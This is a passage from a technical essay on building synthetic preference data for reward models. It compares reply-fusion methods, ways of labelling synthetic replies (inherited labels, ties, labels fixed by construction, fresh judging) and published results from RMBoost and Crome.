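| Five replies from DeepSeek-V3 alone | 58.9% | 59.0% | 0.1 points |

Replacing one model with a much weaker version made almost no difference, but using only one model eliminated the lead. This fits the earlier argument about the candidate pool, because samples from one model tend to share strengths and gaps. However, fusing five samples from Command A alone helped in the test-time experiment. The two experiments used different prompts, models and opponents, so it isn't clear how much variety fusion needs.

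In a test on four languages, fusing two replies raised the win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 6 points, while best-of-N needed roughly twice as many samples for a similar gain. Neither method improved much beyond seven samples. A developer making training data could therefore fuse two or three replies at a time and still get most of the benefit.

The augmenting model needs to be large, at least if it has no special training. Khairi and colleagues tried models with 4 to 111 billion parameters. The small ones were more useful for rating replies than for fusing them. Fusion kept improving with size, gaining 5.5 points between the 27-billion-parameter model and the 111-billion one.

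But the augmenting model doesn't have to know the answers itself, because recognising a good answer among five seems easier than producing one. On geography questions from the training data, Command A alone was right 40.5% of the time, the lowest of the five models, while the best reached 48.9%. Command A's fused replies were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best-of-N winners.

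### When every candidate is wrong

If all the candidates are wrong, best-of-N has to return a wrong answer. In *CoT-based Synthesizer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to do better in this case. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Their synthesizer analyses each candidate and then works out a new answer, and it may reject the majority answer if the reasoning behind it is poor.

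An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote candidate answers to maths and table questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made up to 50 attempts to analyse and combine them. The team kept the attempts that reached the known correct answer. A judge model checked table answers that were too long to match exactly. If all the candidates were wrong, the team told the larger model so and asked it to learn from the mistakes. This process turned 12,000 maths problems into 295,000 training examples. The team used these, with a similar set of table questions, to train an 8-billion-parameter synthesizer.

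On 500 competition maths problems, the synthesizer combined five answers from each of seven models. Its average accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 55.2% for a single answer, 60.8% for a majority vote and 60.0% for best-of-N with an off-the-shelf reward model. Training made a large difference at this size, as an untrained model reached 57.5%, and its combined answers were less accurate than single ones on easier school problems.

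For Llama 3 8B, the synthesizer got 188 of the 500 problems right, while best-of-N with a reward model trained for the task got 171. Nine of the 17 extra problems had no correct candidate. Most of the others had three correct candidates out of five, but the reward model had picked a wrong one. When only one candidate was correct, the synthesizer did slightly worse than the reward model, with 33 right answers against 36.

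The synthesizer is a capable maths model and might have solved some of the nine problems without seeing any candidates, so these problems don't prove that wrong answers contain the parts of a right one. Either way, a developer building preference data can't assume that a fused reply is right or wrong just because all its sources were.

*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) found that models can sometimes do this without being trained for it. Llama 3 8B combined three of its own replies to science questions and programming tasks. Combining them beat picking one by a larger margin when only one of the three was correct, the opposite of the synthesizer's pattern. The model also solved a few problems that all three replies got wrong.

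LM-mixup, which distils several low-quality texts into one better text, is designed for poor inputs. Its training rewards closeness to a reference text, so it needs good examples. Training the synthesizer likewise requires known correct answers. Most open-ended prompts have neither a reference text nor a known correct answer, so Fusion-of-N, which uses a plain instruction, is the easiest of the three methods to apply to ordinary preference data.

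### Keeping what the replies share

A model that fuses replies freely may keep a false claim because it sounds plausible. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) leaves less to the model's judgement. Its method, ConGrs (consensus graphs), treats agreement between replies as a sign that a claim is reliable.

The method first aligns the words of the replies with an algorithm that biologists use to line up protein sequences. This finds the passages that all the replies share in the same order. Five short biographies of the same person by the same model typically shared seven such passages of about eight words each. Where the replies differ between these passages, a small language model groups the versions that mean the same thing. The result is a graph in which each original reply is one path and every passage is labeled with the fraction of replies that contain it.

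To write the new reply, a program keeps each passage if the fraction of replies containing it reaches a threshold, then joins the kept passages in order. With five replies and a threshold of 0.5, a passage must appear in at least three of them. The language model then only repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if too little text is left.

The bread example shows what this rule costs. Of three replies, at least two must make a claim for it to survive. The false claim about the fridge appears only in reply B, so it goes. So do the explanation about starch, the three-month limit and the tip about the oven, which are also only in reply B, and the correct warning against the fridge, which is only in reply A. What remains is to keep the loaf wrapped at room temperature, then slice it and freeze it. That is almost exactly reply C, so the developer gains nothing new for the candidate pool. (These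 three replies also share too few exact words for the alignment step, which suits samples from one model better than a mixed pool.)

The rule works well where truth matters more than detail. Ghosh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B questions with false premises, which it should have declined to answer. It answered 25% of them. The share was 33% when a language model read five replies and wrote down their consensus, and 11% with ConGrs at a threshold of 0.5. For requests for scientific references that support a false claim, the share answered fell from 76% to 33% with the plain consensus and to 11% with ConGrs.

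A step in a mathematical proof can't be dropped just because only one reply contains it, so Ghosh and colleagues used the graph differently for reasoning problems. The graph shows where solutions diverge. The model checks the partial solutions at those points, drops the ones it judges faulty, and writes a final answer based on the rest. With Llama 3.3 70B, this method reached 65% accuracy on a standard maths test, compared with 59% for a majority vote. It never found a correct answer when all five candidates were wrong, which makes it more limited than free fusion, though also safer in one respect.

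### Fused replies in preference pairs

*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) uses fused replies in preference pairs. A model writes several solutions to a problem, and the method keeps the correct ones. The model then lists the decisive steps that these solutions share, which the paper calls pivots, and writes a compact solution around them. In each pair, the fused solution is the chosen reply and one of the remaining correct solutions is the rejected one. The method uses these pairs to train a policy with DPO, not to train a reward model.

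Both replies in such a pair are correct, and the label is meant to teach the policy to reason concisely. But the fused solution is always preferred to the original, so the label can also be predicted from whether a reply was fused. He and colleagues found that DPO performed much worse when a reply's source predicted its label. Their replies came from different models, whereas these differ in how they were made, so the damage may be smaller here. A reward model trained on the same pairs could still learn to give high scores to any trace of fusion, whether or not the reasoning had improved.

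*FuseChat-3.0* (2025) avoids this problem with ordinary replies. It takes several replies from each source model, scores them with a reward model and pairs the best with the worst from the same source, so that differences in style between models don't affect the preference signal. Despite its name, it doesn't merge texts. The equivalent for fusion would be to pair two fused replies, such as the good and the bad fusion in the bread example, which have the same author, the same layout and nearly the same length, and differ only in the advice about the fridge. A fused reply usually differs from its own sources in author, layout and length as well as content. Whether developers may assume that the fused reply is better than its source is a question about labels.

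### How fused replies differ from ordinary ones

Fused replies will often be longer than their sources, since the easiest way to combine several texts is to include something from each. The good fusion about bread has 58 words, about twice the average length of the three replies it combines. Khairi and colleagues print a typical case, in which a user asks whether talking to the audience can improve a comedian's delivery and stage presence. The fused reply has six headed sections, including lists of pitfalls and famous comedians. In their instruction, they ask for the most relevant information but set no limit on length.

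The fusion method matters as much as the number of sources. Ghosh and colleagues used biographies of 25 people to compare ConGrs with another method, which splits replies into claims and keeps the better-supported ones. ConGrs produced about 28 factual claims per biography, and the other method about 48. The shorter ConGrs biographies had fewer true claims (19 against 27) but also far fewer false ones (9 against 21). A developer can also put a length limit in the instruction, but the model may drop a condition or an exception to meet it.

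Whether fused replies are more uniform than ordinary ones depends partly on how much of the text the augmenting model writes itself. Khairi and colleagues measured this by searching the fused replies for passages copied from the sources. When Command A fused its own samples, only 6% to 12% of the text had no match, depending on the language, and for Aya's samples the figure was 8% to 16%. Most of the wording comes from the original models, which should preserve some of their variety. The search can't measure the order and layout of a reply, which the augmenting model chooses every time. Several fusions of the same replies will probably resemble each other closely, so one or two per prompt may be enough.

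A reply fused from the policy's own samples consists mostly of sentences the policy would write. The policy can still be very unlikely to produce the whole reply in one attempt, for example when it contains every good point from five samples and none of their mistakes. If the replies come from five different models, even the individual sentences may be ones the policy is unlikely to write.

Fusion can supply training examples with higher scores than selection can reach. In Khairi and colleagues' geography data, the in-house reward model gave fused replies an average score of 7.86, compared with 7.11 for the best-of-N winners, which it had picked for their high scores. Such examples could be useful for a reward model, because policy training pushes towards replies that score higher than anything in the original pool. The fused replies were also correct more often, so many of their high scores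 were justified. But about 41% of them still had a wrong answer, and a reward model needs accurate labels to tell those apart from the rest.

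## Which preference label should a synthetic reply get?

A synthetic reply can't train a reward model until it belongs to a labelled pair, and at first nobody has judged it. The developer can copy a label from the source reply, declare a tie, decide the order before the augmenting model writes anything, or have people or a judge model compare the replies. Applied to the boiled eggs and the stale bread, the four rules give these labels:

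| Rule | Egg reply rewritten as a list | Fused reply about bread |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit the source's label | The list beats whatever its source beat and loses to whatever beat its source | Unclear, since the three sources may have different labels |
| Declare a tie | The list and its source are equally good | The fused reply is as good as each source |
| Fix the order by construction | A deliberately damaged list loses to its source | The fused reply beats all its sources |
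| Label afresh | A person or a judge model decides | A person or a judge model decides |

### Copying the source's label

A synthetic reply can inherit the original reply's label, which takes no extra work and suits a faithful rewrite. If annotators preferred the egg reply to one with the wrong boiling times, they would presumably prefer the list version too. But the annotators' judgments also took layout into account. They may have chosen a reply because the user had asked for a table and only that reply contained one. Rewriting that reply as prose removes the reason for the label, so the inherited label is probably wrong.

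Suppose that 75% of the original labels are right, and that rewriting reverses the true order in 5% of pairs, regardless of whether the label was right. An inherited label is right if the original label was right and the order held, or if the original label was wrong and the order flipped:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725

So 72.5% of the inherited labels are correct. The loss is only 2.5 points because a few reversals turn a wrong label into a correct one. In practice, reversals are probably most common in close pairs, where annotators also make most of their mistakes. The share of correct labels could range from 70%, if every reversal occurred in a correctly labelled pair, to 80%, if every reversal occurred in a mislabelled one.

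Repeated label errors are a bigger problem than reversals, because nearly every rewrite of a mislabelled pair repeats the original error. If a developer makes ten rewrites for each of 1,000 pairs, about 2,750 of the 10,000 new labels will be wrong, and 2,375 of those will be copies of the same 250 mistakes. When annotators make separate mistakes about similar replies, the errors partly cancel because some favour one kind of reply and some the other, but copies of one mistake all push the reward model in the same direction.

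A fused reply often has no label to inherit. If annotators preferred reply A to reply B, a fusion of the two has one winning source and one losing source. A fused reply can inherit a label only when all its sources had the same result against some other reply, D. If they all beat D, the fused reply probably does too, although the augmenting model could have added an error. If they all lost to D, inheriting the loss makes little sense, since the developer fused them to get something better. The trained synthesizer described earlier solved nine maths problems for which every candidate was wrong, and inherited labels would have marked those nine correct answers as failures.

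### Declaring a tie

Let Δ be the gap between the scores of two replies labelled as a tie, and let σ(Δ) stand for 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), the Bradley–Terry probability that the first one wins. The tie loss in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is the average of two ordinary losses, one for each possible winner. (The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign in front of the tie term, which would push tied scores apart, but its text makes clear that the gap should shrink.) The loss is smallest at Δ = 0 and grows as the scores separate:

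| Score gap Δ | Tie loss | Loss for an ordered pair with the chosen reply ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.02 |

The strength of the correction is the distance between σ(Δ) and ½. If the reward model already scores a reply and its rewrite equally, Δ = 0 and the pair produces no correction. An ordered label on the same pair would start to separate the two scores, even though they were correctly equal.

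*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability, alongside a win for either reply. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses such a model to train a reward model for generated video, because the plain Bradley–Terry model often gave tied pairs sizeable score gaps. A parameter k, greater than 1, controls how likely ties are. In the standard form, two replies with equal scores tie with probability (k − 1) / (k + 1), which is two thirds for the paper's choice of k = 5. When the scores differ by 2, the probability of a tie is still 38%.

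People often consider two replies equally good. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) counted ties in 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies from two chatbots. Users declared a tie in 34.9% of comparisons between models from the same family and in 28.8% of comparisons between models from different families. Ties between a reply and its faithful rewrite are probably at least as common. But a developer who labels every such pair a tie is assuming, without measuring, that people would consider the two equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* had no human-labelled data with ties to test against.

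The assumption fails when readers prefer one format. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* treats formatting as a trait that never determines a reply's quality, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study mostly preferred the more structured version. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the egg list to the paragraph. To predict that share, a Bradley–Terry reward model must score the list ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the paragraph. The tie label instead trains the model to score them equally, which predicts that only 50% prefer the list.

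A developer who knows the share of readers, p, can use it in the loss −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ). The tie loss is the special case p = ½, which applies both when readers don't care about the format and when half strongly want a list and the other half strongly want prose. A reward model that gives each reply only one score can't represent the difference between these situations.

A tie label is also wrong when the content changes, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that a paraphrase can change content by accident. The egg table without the altitude note is worse than its source, and a tie label would teach the reward model that the omission doesn't matter.

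A tie is nearly always the wrong label for a fused reply, because the reply was meant to improve on its sources. A tie can also contradict the developer's existing labels. If annotators preferred A to B, labeling the fused reply equal to both implies that A and B are equal too. A tie makes sense only if the augmenting model copied one source almost unchanged, in which case the fused reply adds little to the candidate pool.

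### Putting the fused reply first

When the order is fixed by construction, the way the developer made the replies determines the label. This rule gives no label for a rewrite that only changes the format, but it does apply if the developer has the augmenting model damage a reply, for example by deleting the altitude note from the egg list. A program or a person can confirm that the note is gone, so the label is fairly reliable.

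The rule that a fused reply beats its sources is much less safe. The best evidence for it comes from Khairi and colleagues, whose fused replies did better on average than the best-of-N winners. But best-of-N often misses the best reply, so beating its winner doesn't mean beating every source. In their translation test, the fused version scored higher on average than the best of the five candidates in only three of ten languages. In the other seven, a developer who always ranked the fused translation above every source would often have ranked it wrongly against the strongest one.

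Maryanskyy and colleagues got a far worse result. They gave 42 tasks, including coding, ethics, summarising and fiction, to Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet then blended the three replies into one. A panel of three judge models compared the blend with a separate reply from Claude Opus, counting ties as half a win. The blend's win rate was 17.9%, and the panel didn't prefer it on a single task. Two judge models from outside the panel gave it a win rate of 31.2%, still a clear loss.

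The separate Opus reply came from the same model as one of the three sources, so the result is a reasonable warning about the rule, even though that reply wasn't itself a source. Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that blending dilutes the best reply and can introduce contradictions. The augmenting model may also matter. Sonnet had to improve on replies from three strong models and was told to blend elements of each, whereas Khairi and colleagues used a large augmenting model and told it to leave out the weak parts. Telling a model to combine the best parts doesn't guarantee a better reply, so a developer needs to test the rule with the particular augmenting model, prompt and sources.

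A more cautious version places the fused reply above only the source that annotators ranked lowest. Even this can fail, since the bad fusion about bread is arguably worse than reply B.

### RMBoost: choosing the label first

The most developed version of labelling by construction is *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Its augmenting model edits a single reply to change its quality, so the method is neither format rewriting nor fusion. But the paper trains reward models on the resulting pairs, which tests the labelling rule directly.

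For each prompt, the augmenting model first writes one reply. The developer then chooses a label for a second reply, "more preferred" or "less preferred", before that reply is written. The augmenting model receives the prompt, the first reply, the label and a list of quality aspects. It selects a few aspects and writes a second reply that is better or worse on them, to match the label. For question answering, the list covers relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness. In one of the paper's examples, the model makes a summary worse in coverage and accuracy.

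By default, a judge model then checks the pair, and the developer drops the pair if the judge's ranking doesn't match the intended order. The question-answering prompt also includes source passages and a reference answer written by a person. These presumably make it easier to write a reply that is reliably better or worse, but most everyday prompts have neither.

The team compared RMBoost with three other ways to make preference pairs:

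- RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) samples two replies, and a judge model picks the better one.
- West-of-N scores a pool of replies with an existing reward model and pairs the best with the worst.
- RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) writes one reply with a prompt that asks for a good answer and the other with a prompt that asks for a bad one.

PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, wrote the synthetic replies. The researchers trained four small reward models on three datasets: QA Feedback (about 15,000 training pairs of answers to questions), Ultra Feedback (about 34,000 pairs on general prompts), and TLDR (about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts). They measured how often each reward model picked the labelled winner in held-out pairs. The table gives the percentages for the smallest Gemini model, Gemini-Nano-1. Results for synthetic data alone are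 before the slash, and results for a mixture of real and synthetic data are after it.

| Training data | QA Feedback | Ultra Feedback | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| RLAIF | 56.3 / 61.3 | 62.9 / 76.2 | 68.8 / 73.8 |
| West-of-N | 59.4 / 60.9 | 73.1 / 88.3 | 70.3 / 75.0 |
| RLCD | 60.2 / 64.1 | 73.4 / 88.7 | 70.7 / 76.6 |
| RMBoost | 61.3 / 68.0 | 74.6 / 90.2 | 71.5 / 77.3 |

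Compared with real pairs alone, the mixture with RMBoost did better on all three datasets, and the mixture with RLAIF did worse on all three. But with every method, training on synthetic data alone gave lower accuracy than training on real data.

RMBoost's lead over RLCD is less certain than its lead over RLAIF. With Gemini-Nano-2 and PaLM 2-XXS, the RMBoost mixture was between 0 and 4.7 points ahead of the RLCD mixture. When those two models trained on synthetic data alone, RLCD was slightly ahead in four of six comparisons. Every accuracy in the table is a rounded multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the team tested on 256 pairs at a time. If so, the 3.9-point lead over RLCD on QA Feedback is a difference of ten pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of two or three points. The pattern across datasets and models is more convincing than any single gap.

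Shen and colleagues describe their test labels as human ratings, but He and colleagues note that GPT-4 produced the Ultra Feedback ratings. The largest gain in the table, 10.5 points on Ultra Feedback, therefore shows better agreement with GPT-4 and not necessarily with people. Shen and colleagues also kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least 1.5 points, so that test includes few pairs of similar quality.

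Further experiments varied parts of the method:

- Replacing the list of aspects with a general request for a good or bad reply lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on QA Feedback, 2 points on Ultra Feedback and 1.6 points on TLDR.
- Using an existing reference reply as the winner, and asking the augmenting model only for a worse version, raised accuracy by 0.8 points on QA Feedback and 2 points on TLDR but lowered it by 0.8 points on Ultra Feedback.
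- Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 as the augmenting model gave better reward models on both datasets tested.
- Mixing seven synthetic pairs with every real one made the reward model worse in a pilot study. In the main mixtures, between 30% and 50% of the pairs were synthetic.

Damaging an existing reply requires only one new reply per pair. But the winner then always comes from the reference data and the loser from the augmenting model, so a reward model could learn to recognise which source a reply came from. The basic version of RMBoost avoids this because one model writes both replies and either can be the winner. It still leaves length as a clue, since the preferred replies on QA Feedback tended to be longer than the rejected ones.

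### When the augmenting model doesn't deliver the order

Shen and colleagues claim that choosing the label first reduces label noise. A judge in RLAIF has to weigh several qualities at once and sometimes picks the wrong reply, whereas the augmenting model in RMBoost only has to follow an instruction, which they expect language models to do well.

They support the claim with a calculation. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on real pairs in which each example has a weight:

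weight = probability of the example in the synthetic data / probability of the example in real, correctly labelled data

Training is unbiased if every weight is 1. Suppose a judge labels an RLAIF pair by picking one reply when nearly all readers would choose the other. Real data would almost never contain that label, so the weight is very large because its denominator is close to zero. The weight for an RMBoost pair has the same term in its denominator, but Shen and colleagues cancel it by arguing that a developer can add every pair in both orders, switching the label to match, so that each label occurs half the time.

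The cancellation fails because switching the order of the replies only balances how often each label occurs across the whole dataset. The term in the denominator is the probability of a label for two particular replies, and switching their order doesn't change which one is better. Suppose the augmenting model was asked for a worse reply, but 95% of readers would prefer what it wrote. Real data would contain the intended label only 5% of the time so, other things being equal, this pair gets 19 times the weight of a pair that 95% of readers would order as intended. RMBoost's weights stay moderate only if the augmenting model follows its instructions, which is the assumption in dispute.

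A synthetic pair's intended preference order may not always hold. In the paper's filtering step, the judge model's preference differed from the intended order in about 25% of RMBoost pairs, compared with under 5% of RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues suggest that RLCD's rate is lower because it changes only one aspect at a time. Readers could easily disagree about an edit that makes a reply more complete but less relevant.

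Some of the disagreements must be the judge's mistakes, but we can't tell how many from the 25% rate alone. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the augmenting model's, then the augmenting model produced the intended order in about 92% of pairs. If the judge is right 95% of the time, which the RLCD figure makes plausible for clear contrasts, the share falls to about 78%. Filtering out the disagreements helps in both cases, because a wrong label remains only if the augmenting model and the judge are both wrong about the same pair. With the 80% judge, about 98% of the remaining labels would be right.

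Skipping the filter lowered accuracy surprisingly little, by 0.6 points on QA Feedback and 1.2 points on Ultra Feedback, with no change on TLDR. Many of the rejected pairs may have been in the right order, or so close in quality that either label was defensible. A developer short of compute could reasonably skip the check when asking for an obvious fault, such as a missing step. The check seems worth having for fused replies, where it's less clear which reply is better.

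### Asking for a fresh label

Labelling each synthetic reply afresh requires no assumption about what the augmenting model did. The same procedure works for rewrites, fused replies and damaged replies, and it can detect both a condition dropped from the reply and a real preference for lists. However, every reply or pair needs a new judgement, and the label's reliability depends on the judge.

A judge model can compare two replies or score each one separately. He and colleagues tested both methods with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, then trained policies on the resulting pairs with DPO. Policies based on separate scores from 0 to 9 averaged 43.5 across five benchmarks, versus 41.5 for direct comparisons. Asking the judge to follow a detailed checklist lowered the average to 40.3. Because these results come from DPO, a reward model might not show the same differences.

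Scoring replies separately takes fewer judgments than comparing them directly when there are many candidates. The nine replies in the earlier example need nine scores, compared with 36 direct comparisons. The scores also show which pairs are close. Pairs with a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points gave He and colleagues the best results. A reply and its rewrite will often get the same score, which gives the developer some evidence for a tie.

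Whole-number scores may be too coarse to register a small improvement from fusion, so comparing the replies directly can help. The judge should be able to call a tie, but some judge models overuse this option. In Maryanskyy and colleagues' follow-up test, GPT-4o-mini declared a tie in 99.6% of 1,260 comparisons.

### Can the model that fused a reply also judge it?

Suppose the augmenting model wrongly treats the fridge as the best place to keep bread. If it uses reply B's advice in the fusion and then compares the result with reply A, it will probably repeat the mistake and mark the bad fusion as better. This can happen even if the model doesn't favour its own writing, because the same error affects both the writing and the judging. A different judge model might not make that error. Judges can also favour text from related models, which is another reason to use separate models for writing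 and judging.

There is little direct evidence on this arrangement. Khairi and colleagues found no sign that their augmenting model favored its own replies when fusing, but they used GPT-4o to judge the finished text, so they didn't test how the model would judge its own fusions. In Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet wrote the blends and was also one of the three judges. It gave its own blends a win rate of 23.4%, compared with 13.1% from GPT-5-mini and 34.5% from DeepSeek-V3. Sonnet clearly didn't rate its blends above the Opus replies overall, but with so few judges and no human ratings, the figures can't show whether it overrated its own work.

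No one seems to have measured how often judge models agree with people about fused replies. For ordinary pairs, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong judge models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure includes pairs with an obvious winner. A fused reply shares much of its text with its sources, so the choice between them may depend on a single altered claim, and agreement could well be lower.

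The nearest comparison comes from a medical setting. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) had two people choose between answers from a multi-agent system and a single agent on 120 queries. Judge models agreed with these evaluators less often than the evaluators agreed with each other, and the paper recommends using judges alongside people, not in place of them. The evaluators had no clinical training. The judges mostly scored answers one at a time while the people compared pairs, which may explain part of the lower agreement.

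Developers who measure agreement themselves should count matching decisions rather than rely on correlation. A judge that scores every reply exactly one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judge models on answers drawn from retrieved documents and found that a high correlation didn't guarantee human-like judging. For preference labels, the useful measure is the share of fused–source pairs on which the judge and the human majority pick the same winner, with ties counted separately.

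The labeller should also not know which reply is the fused one. Shuffling the order and hiding the model names isn't always enough, because the text can reveal which reply was fused. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a training pipeline that fuses sampled replies, reports that phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" appeared in the fused replies. Its instructions therefore tell the augmenting model to answer the user directly and never mention the candidates.

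## Does the added data make a better reward model?

No published experiment seems to train a reward model on fused replies, or on data enlarged only with format rewrites. The nearest experiments use replies that a language model improved, damaged or paraphrased, or noisy copies of the numbers that represent a reply inside a model. Several report large gains, but it is harder to tell where a gain comes from. A reward model can score higher because of what it learns from these particular pairs, because it has more pairs of any kind, or because the new pairs happen to resemble the test.

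### Why the baseline has to be the same size

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on 60,000 pairs and another on the same pairs plus 150,000 synthetic ones. Both go through their data once, in batches of 256. The first model gets about 234 updates and the second about 820. If the second does better, the reason may be the extra updates rather than the synthetic data.

A fair baseline therefore needs as many pairs as the augmented set, and what the comparison tests depends on where the extra pairs come from. Repeating the original pairs tests whether extra training time explains the gain. Sampling new replies and labelling them with a judge model tests whether editing replies is any better than generating new ones. Collecting the same number of new human judgements would test whether synthetic pairs can replace human-labelled ones, but researchers rarely do this because augmentation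 is meant to avoid that expense. RMBoost makes the second kind of comparison, against other synthetic pairs.

### Crome: changing one quality at a time

The numbers in that example are the settings of Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), a Google DeepMind method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Crome starts with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to augment them. Gemini first identifies five qualities that decide how good a reply is, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then writes the upgraded and degraded replies described earlier, changing one quality at a time.

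The team also makes tied pairs without rewriting anything, by attaching two existing replies to an unrelated prompt. For instance, the egg paragraph and the egg list are equally useless to someone who asks how to renew a passport, so that pair gets a tie label. Because the two replies differ in layout and length, the reward model learns that these differences alone should not change the score.

Together these steps produce about 11 synthetic pairs for every original one. A reward model trained on the original data then scores them, and the team keeps only the pairs that this model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so this filter keeps fewer than one in four synthetic pairs.

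The researchers compared Crome with training on the original pairs alone and with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar number of pairs built from replies to other prompts. They trained both Bradley–Terry reward models and pairwise models, which take two replies together and predict which is better. The table shows average accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

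| Base model and type | Original pairs | RRM | Crome | Crome's lead over RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 | 2.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 | 5.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 | 5.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 | 4.46 |

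The abstract puts the gain at up to 5.4 points, and the introduction also gives 4.5. Neither figure appears in the table, where Crome's lead over RRM ranges from 1.11 to 5.50 points. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model are averaged over three training runs. The average scores for RRM and Crome varied by less than 0.3 points between those runs, so Crome's leads there are not due to chance. The other models had one run each.

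Crome's lead over RRM is more reliable than its lead over the original pairs alone, because RRM's training set is about as large as Crome's. Crome gained up to 17 points over the original pairs alone, but the largest gain came with the small pairwise Gemma, which had barely learned anything from those pairs. Trained on them alone, it scored 53.75% on average, where guessing gives 50%, and did worse than guessing on safety and reasoning. RRM's very different extra pairs also raised its score by more than 12 points, so it probably needed more training of almost any kind.

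### Where Crome's gains come from

Much of Crome's lead over RRM comes from the safety category. With the 9-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, Crome was 10.9 points ahead on safety and 1.4 points ahead on reasoning, but 0.9 points behind on chat and 3.3 points behind on harder chat. Without safety, Crome trails RRM by about a point on average, both with this model and with the pairwise Qwen model. With the other four models, it still leads by 1.3 to 4 points, mostly because of reasoning.

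RRM may also be an unusually weak baseline on safety. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* trained its own version of RRM on different data, and the 9-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. Crome's improvement on safety is real, since it also beat the original pairs by about 15 points with the Bradley–Terry model. But if RRM, the equal-size baseline, is weak on safety, Crome's lead there is larger than it would be over a better baseline.

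The results on held-out UltraFeedback pairs are more awkward. These come from the same source as the original training data, and Crome did not improve on them at all:

| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.60 | 79.14 | 61.48 |
| RRM | 74.75 | 83.46 | 65.69 |
| Crome | 74.00 | 85.46 | 69.81 |

One explanation, favorable to Crome, is that some UltraFeedback labels reward length or layout, so a reward model that has learned to ignore these will disagree with such labels more often. A less favorable explanation is that RewardBench resembles the synthetic pairs. Its reasoning category, for example, sets correct solutions against faulty ones, and training on replies that Gemini has damaged in one respect helps a model spot faults. Judging ordinary pairs, where two decent replies differ in many small ways, is a different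 task. Both explanations could be partly right. Human labels on ordinary pairs would help to separate them, but the UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4.

The last column is the most relevant to format. reWordBench takes RewardBench pairs and changes their wording or appearance in ways that should leave the better reply better. Some changes paraphrase the text or translate it into Spanish and back, others add typing errors or stray quotation marks, and one swaps the usual answer formats in arithmetic problems, such as LaTeX and Markdown. Crome never trained on these changes as such, yet its pairwise 9-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy on 21 of the 23 changes shown. (The benchmark wasn't public, so the team rebuilt it from its published description.)

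Even so, the Bradley–Terry model trained with Crome lost almost 16 points between RewardBench and reWordBench. Part of that loss may be legitimate, because deleting a word or translating a text twice can alter its meaning. The rest suggests that a reward model trained on 150,000 extra pairs designed to make it robust can still rank replies differently when someone rephrases them.

The results also depend on which model augments the data. When the team replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the pairwise version's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The researchers take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't just pass on a strong model's knowledge. That seems right, but by these numbers half or more of the lead depended on the stronger model.

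### Paraphrases with tie labels

The closest test of format rewriting is an ablation in the same study. The researchers kept the upgraded and degraded replies and varied only the tied pairs. One version had no ties, and another used the unrelated prompts described above. For a third, they paraphrased a reply and tied the paraphrase to its source. For a fourth, they rewrote the rejected reply to match the chosen one's content but kept the rejected reply's style, then tied the rewrite to the chosen reply.

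Every version with ties did better than the version without them. Making ties from unrelated prompts gave the best result on RewardBench, and matching the content of the rejected reply gave the best result on reWordBench. Making ties from paraphrases also improved the reward model, but another method worked better on each benchmark.

Paraphrasing a reply risks accidentally changing its content. The researchers also object that the small stylistic differences in a paraphrase don't reflect the much greater variety of replies that a reward model will later score. Attaching two existing replies to an unrelated prompt avoids both problems, because no facts can be lost in rewriting and the two replies differ as real replies do.

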